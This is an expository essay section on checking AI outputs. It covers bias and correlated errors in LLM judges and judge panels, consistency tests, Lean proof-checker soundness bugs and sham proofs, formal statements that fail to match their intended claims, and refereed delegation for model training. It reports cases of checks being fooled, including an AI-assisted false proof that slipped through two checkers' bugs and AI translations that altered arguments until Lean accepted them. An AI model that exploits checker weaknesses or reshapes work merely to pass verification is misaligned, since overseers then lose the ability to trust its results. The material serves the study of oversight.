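Seeing the answer can also sway the judge, especially if it comes with a convincing explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on ten judges that read both images and text. Telling them to answer the question themselves before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. A judge that answers first is closer to a second computer, but it has still seen the first result. Baily had probably also seen the published figure for χ Cephei when he recomputed it and got the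 same wrong result.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. They first needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. Their measure, CAPA, is

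(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with m options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, if all wrong options are equally likely. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 0.49 + 0.03 = 52% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is 0.24 ÷ 0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that both hesitate between A and B count as partly agreeing even if their first choices differ.)

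Nine judges then graded written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The similarity scores came from the same questions in multiple-choice form. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was weakest for the largest judges.

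For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Qwen2.5-72B therefore ranked the two in the wrong order. It must also have accepted many wrong answers from both, unless the models did much better without the options.

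Using a judge that did not write any of the answers is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism. But the experiment does not prove that similarity causes it. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody has a good way to do.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

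### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers sometimes use a panel of judges and go with the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel provides.

Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and take the average over k judges. If their errors are independent and each score has variance v, the average has variance v/k. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ, the variance rises to v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

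effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's vote matched it on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

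All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may have been reasonable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also argues that shared difficulty explains just 6.8% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent panel. That figure may be too low, because Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item can be hard for language models but easy for people.

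*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

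Ignoring the correlation can also make weak evidence look strong. In one test, Hossain and colleagues had ten small models compare two sets of responses, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from the results. They found a statistically significant difference between the sets in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as independent evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

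Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. This measure reflects the judges' independence but not their accuracy, and the small judges were right only 66% of the time on average. The mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly better than the six leading judges (90.0%) but worse than GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

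Their averages allow a rough comparison of how many errors each kind of checker would catch. The six leading judges were wrong on about 11 pairs in 100. A small judge would disagree with a leading one on about 6.2 of those 11, and a second leading judge from another company would disagree on about 5.7. But the small judge would disagree on 35 pairs in 100 in total, and the second leading judge on only 11. Reviewing every disagreement with the small judge would therefore take three times as much work and find very few extra errors.

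Choosing judges from different companies made little difference in these studies. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for the rest, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which tested six judges on Korean customer-support conversations, found that judges agreed about as often with judges from their own provider as with those from others. The family effect was larger among 17 models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, but the 17 models were still equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

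### When both models accept a false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of models that judged the same claims separately. They used five data sets and 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims ranged from simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, to common misconceptions and statements about film reviews. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models accept.

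The researchers read each model's verdict both from its own preference for answering yes or no and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

The joint-error formula explains why mixing families helped so little with one type of probe, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Suppose that both models accept the same share of false claims, p. False agreement is then p² + ρp(1 − p):

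| False claims each model accepts | False agreement at ρ = 0.36 | False agreement at ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

When each model has a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation removes 1.6 percentage points of false agreement. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% removes 3.0 points, even with the correlation still at 0.36. A less correlated pair can also be worse overall. If both of its models accept 23% of false claims, false agreement is back up to 9.9%.

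The measured benefit was smaller than 1.6 points partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the formula's correlation term was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them, while the term for independent errors was 4.9% within and 5.1% across. The total was therefore about one point lower across families. With the second type of probe, the total was no lower across families. Among models of similar size, neither type of probe showed a reliable difference.

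Using probes instead of the models' own answers helped more, lowering false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% after Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, as the independent term fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The least correlated pair of models did not always have the lowest rate of false agreement. On the simple facts, its rate was 4.9%, while the best pair's was 0.6%. Across all pairs and data sets, the rate ranged from about 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

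Correlation may become a larger concern. When each model accepts 20% of false claims, the correlation term accounts for a little over half of false agreement. For judges as accurate as those Hossain and colleagues tested, which erred on 8% of items with a correlation of 0.56, it accounts for nearly nine-tenths.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Developers can measure false agreement only if they know which claims are false, and they most need a checker when they don't know. Some errors can be detected without an answer key because they break a rule that correct answers must follow. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such rules to test single models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found, for example, that GPT-4's forecasts of a sports record could move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve.

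Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to two models. They asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The test then proves that false agreement is at least 6%, while the actual figure is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent even though both are wrong.

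When both models make this consistent mistake, the test misses it, just as a difference check misses the error in a smooth column computed from the wrong formula. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other analysis of the same unlabelled verdicts can do better. If both models answer that 61 is the larger number and not the smaller, they give the same verdicts they would give if it really were larger, so only outside knowledge can distinguish the two cases.

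The test detected 30% to 78% of false agreements in the models' own answers, depending on the data set, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The lowest rate was on questions about short passages, for a type of probe trained on both claims in each pair. In 73% of its false agreements, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore make its errors harder to detect with a consistency test.

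On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The test could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% of them were false. It also depends on each pair of claims being written so that at most one is true, because accepting two true claims is not an error.

### Finding the errors that agreement hides

Some of the claims that both models accepted must be false. To help reviewers decide which ones to check, Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to rank the accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

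The better detector scored 0.82 on data like its training data. On data sets not used in training, the detectors' average scores were between 0.64 and 0.66. Some combinations of models and data scored well below 0.5, which is worse than picking claims to review at random. For the simple facts, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of accepted claims found 78% of the shared errors when the detector had been trained on similar facts, but 38% when it had not.

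A simpler method did better on unfamiliar data. It flagged the claims on which the less confident of the two probes was nearest its decision threshold, and scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. This method needs no examples of shared errors, although the probes were trained on labelled claims.

Reading both models' internal activity gave no advantage over reading only the better model's. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones on the same kind of data, scored 0.90. As with false agreement, improving accuracy helped more than adding a second model.

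### Checking worked solutions

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check written-out solutions rather than short claims, and found a clearer benefit from mixing families. The study used 37 models and nine tests. It measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions, which in the example at the start of this section is 82% minus 60%, or 22 points. This gain was usually largest when the checker came from a different family than the model that wrote the solution, and smallest when a model checked its own work.

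More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose written solutions more closely resembled their own. A checker that reasons like the solver may find the same faulty step convincing, though this would matter less for a one-sentence claim.

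Some of the pattern could have another cause, since a strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where its mistakes may be difficult for anyone to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, sets out a stricter comparison. It hides which model wrote each answer, adjusts for how readily checkers accept each model's errors, and then tests whether a checker is still more likely to accept its own errors.

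Asking a model to check its own answer may also add little because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The newer models gained almost nothing from checking their answers a second time.

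Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. A checker can test a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, which is much easier than solving it. The checker has no such shortcut for a question of fact. If it has learned the same falsehood as the model that answered, it will accept the wrong answer.

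## Machine-checked proofs and step-by-step settlement of disagreements

A completed Sudoku either obeys the rules of the puzzle or it doesn't, so the check works even if the checker and the solver tend to make the same mistakes. Proof checkers extend this kind of check to mathematics. Refereed delegation, a method from cryptography, applies it to disputes about a program's output by narrowing each dispute until a referee has only one step to check.

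### How a proof checker works

A machine-checked proof and the theorem it proves are both written in a formal language, such as Lean, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. For example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can be stated formally as "if m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c." The proof supplies c = a + b and cites the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that the rule exists and that it applies here. If the proof supplied c = ab instead, the kernel would reject it, because no rule turns 2a + 2b into 2ab.

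Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a finished proof to a cryptographic certificate. A person or an AI model can search for the proof by any method, and nobody has to trust the search, because the kernel checks the result.

A wrong table can have smooth differences, and a language model can give consistent but wrong answers about a claim and its opposite. But a false statement has no valid proof, so a kernel that works properly never accepts a proof of it. Users still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, the assumptions that every proof starts from, and check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

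The axioms are the easiest part to inspect, because Lean can list the ones a proof uses. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. The proof is 13 million lines long, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains none of the placeholders that Lean allows for unproved steps.

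### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 will eventually turn any positive whole number into 1. The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

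They had long advised people to run important proofs through several separately written checkers, but this proof had also passed a slightly old version of nanoda, the main alternative. Nanoda made the check that the kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof placed its faulty expression where that bug would let it through. The current version of nanoda no longer had the bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had adapted that part of the code from the kernel, much as table makers had inherited Vlacq's errors.

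De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two different bugs. This is fair, but the checkers' error rates can't simply be multiplied. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, both accept one in a million only if the proofs are unrelated to the bugs. Someone who wants a false proof to pass will look for cases where both checkers fail. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

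In September the security firm Trail of Bits found another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a very short sham proof that Lean accepted. Even so, Breitner, in *Riemann con leche* (2026), had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to.

Breitner, who works on Lean, counts 36 checkers in a public collection that the developers encourage people to add to. He also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Another program has to check the proof about con-leche, but after that the proof covers every theorem people later check with con-leche.

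### The formal statement and the intended claim

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number that is 3 or more. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

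Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases left to prove, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

A Lean expert can usually spot such a slip in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project had not met anyone who had checked all the important ones. The project considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but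 they could still make it too easy to prove.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Readers could easily assume that "comes with Lean code" meant that Lean had checked the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed this.

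The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026) point out that an AI model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not follow the company's written proof. The formal theorem still holds, but people who study the written proof may be reading an argument that no machine has checked.

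Adding more checkers doesn't help with any of this. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, yet 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. A second person has to read the formal statement, preferably before seeing the claim it should match, since people tend to find the meaning they expect.

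A tool called Comparator makes this reading easier. According to a description on Ecosyste.ms, the user supplies a short trusted file containing only the statement. Comparator then checks that the long submitted file proves that statement, with the same definitions and no unauthorised axioms, so people need to read only the trusted file.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of n on–off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the number of steps any algorithm needs in the worst case grows exponentially with n, to at least about 2^(δn) for some fixed number δ above 0. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

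OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations on October 26, 2026, each with a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the two companies' models had found their algorithms on the same day, October 16. Both papers give the running time as

2^O(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

so the exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and eventually falls below any fixed δ. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower time, with log log n squared. Ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is this fraction of n:

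| Number of switches | In both papers | In OpenAI's Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 | 1.8 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 2^100,000,000 | 0.0027 | 0.071 |

Both columns shrink towards 0, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. (Neither has any practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting when there are fewer than 2^131,071 switches.)

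The day after the announcement, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, also reported reading OpenAI's formal statement and finding it correct for the slower bound. Since the kernel had accepted the proof and the statement was correct, the hypothesis was already refuted, and a second proof could make the refutation only slightly more certain.

Anthropic's proof added a machine check of the faster bound, which OpenAI's Lean code left out. It also provided a second formal statement of the problem, so a wrong definition in one was less likely to go unnoticed. It gave some protection against a kernel bug too, because the bug would have had to affect two different proofs.

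Both proofs also had the weakness of measuring time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, used Claude to write the missing link between the two models for both proofs and reported in early November that it passed the checks, although some steps remained in prose. The choice of model hardly matters for the hypothesis itself, because switching between standard models of a computer at most raises the running time to a fixed power. Cubing 2^f, for example, gives 2^(3f), and if f becomes a negligible fraction of n, so does 3f.

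Anthropic's check that its Lean proof matched its paper was also weak. AI models wrote the proof, and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so this is about the weakest kind of second reading. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

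The two papers also reached the same bound, which is striking because many different bounds would have refuted the hypothesis, whereas a logarithm has only one correct value. The match suggests that the models took similar routes, perhaps because they had learned from the same research. That would be a reason to discount their agreement in a vote, but it doesn't weaken a checked proof, because the kernel tests each step regardless of how the model found it.

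A month later, both companies proved, again on the same day, that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) in Anthropic's paper and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) in OpenAI's. These results can both be right, unlike two different values for the same logarithm, because each is only a minimum, and Anthropic's is higher.

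Machine checking is valuable for results like these because errors in long proofs can go unnoticed for a long time. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before the mathematician Harald Helfgott found a serious mistake in it. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had first written the whole argument in a formal language.

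### Settling a dispute one step at a time

Most computations don't come with a proof. When Maskelyne's two computers disagreed, the comparer had to work out which was right. In 2011 the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed how a referee can settle a similar dispute over a computer program's output while doing almost none of the computation.

Suppose that two companies run the same program on the same input for a million steps and return different results. The contents of the computer's memory at any moment are its state. Both companies began in the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a step at which they went from the same state to different states. To find it, the referee asks both companies for their state at the halfway point. If the states match, the companies diverged later. If not, they diverged earlier. The referee then halves the remaining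 stretch in the same way:

| Round | Step the referee asks about | The two states | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 625,000 to 750,000 |

Ten rounds leave fewer than a thousand steps, and twenty leave only one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The referee runs that step from the state both companies accept and sees which company got it wrong. To save time, the companies send a hash of each state instead of the full state. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible, so neither company can change its account later.

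An honest company always wins. All the states it reports are correct, so the last state the two companies agree on is also correct. When the referee runs the next step from there, the result will match the honest company's. The other company can lie about the states in between, but that only changes which of its false steps the referee checks.

The method therefore needs only one honest party rather than an honest majority. If ten companies run the program and nine return the same false result, the tenth can still prove them wrong. Suppose three companies each independently return a wrong result 1% of the time. Two or more are wrong together about 0.03% of the time, which can defeat a majority vote. The referee can get a wrong result only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.0001% of the time.

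If both companies return the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee finds one company's error and accepts the other's wrong answer. Correlated errors can therefore make the method fail, but only if they affect every party.

### Refereeing machine-learning programs

Companies often pay others to train or run a model. A provider could save money by stopping training early, or could secretly train the model to misbehave. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to catch both.

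A model's state can take up many gigabytes, and a single training step involves a huge amount of arithmetic, so the referee in Verde narrows the dispute in two stages. The first finds the training step where the providers diverged, and the second finds the operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee usually needs to compute only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can settle it by checking the customer's design for the model.

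Arun and colleagues also divided the disputed steps into more than two parts each round, instead of halving them. If each provider sends 100 hashes at a time, three rounds are enough for a million training steps, because 100³ is a million. Repeating some of the training to produce the later hashes adds only about 1% to the providers' work, or about 5% with 20 hashes at a time. Sending fewer hashes saves storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, 100 saved states take up a few terabytes and 20 take up a few hundred gigabytes.

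This works only if two honest providers get the same result down to the last bit. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest provider could lose a dispute only because its hardware differed from the referee's.

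Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip do the additions in the same order. On an A100, a chip used in data centres, RepOps added 58% to the time needed to run a model with one billion parameters and 67% to the time needed to train it. On a smaller chip, training took almost five times as long. Counting both providers, running the model on A100s takes about 3.2 times as much computing as running it once unchecked. Cryptographic proofs, which need no second provider, take at least 10,000 times as much.

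RepOps worked only when each provider used a single chip, but developers train large models on many chips at once. Arun and colleagues left support for multiple chips to later work. They also warned that the providers must be unlikely to collude or have related faults, which could happen if they rented space in the same data centre.

Even when it works perfectly, refereed delegation shows only that someone ran the program correctly. If a model has learned a false claim, every honest provider will return the same false answer, and the referee will accept that answer even if a dishonest provider returns the true one.

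### Outputs that allow neither check

A proof checker needs a formal statement of what counts as correct, and a referee needs an exact procedure that leads to the correct result. A fourteen-digit logarithm has both, but neither exists for deciding whether a résumé suits a job, whether a summary leaves out something important, or what illness a patient has. Even if two providers showed that they ran the same diagnostic model correctly, the diagnosis could still be wrong.

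Computer code falls in between. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification. Requiring such a proof would have exposed the circle mistake in the AI-written missile programs if the specification had required that no circle of the given radius contain all three points. But someone who believed the relevant circle was the one through the three points could have written that into the specification too, and the faulty programs would then have passed.

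Many outputs mix parts a machine can check with parts it can't. If a model writes a company's budget for next year, a program can recheck every sum, but nobody can check the sales forecast until the year is over.
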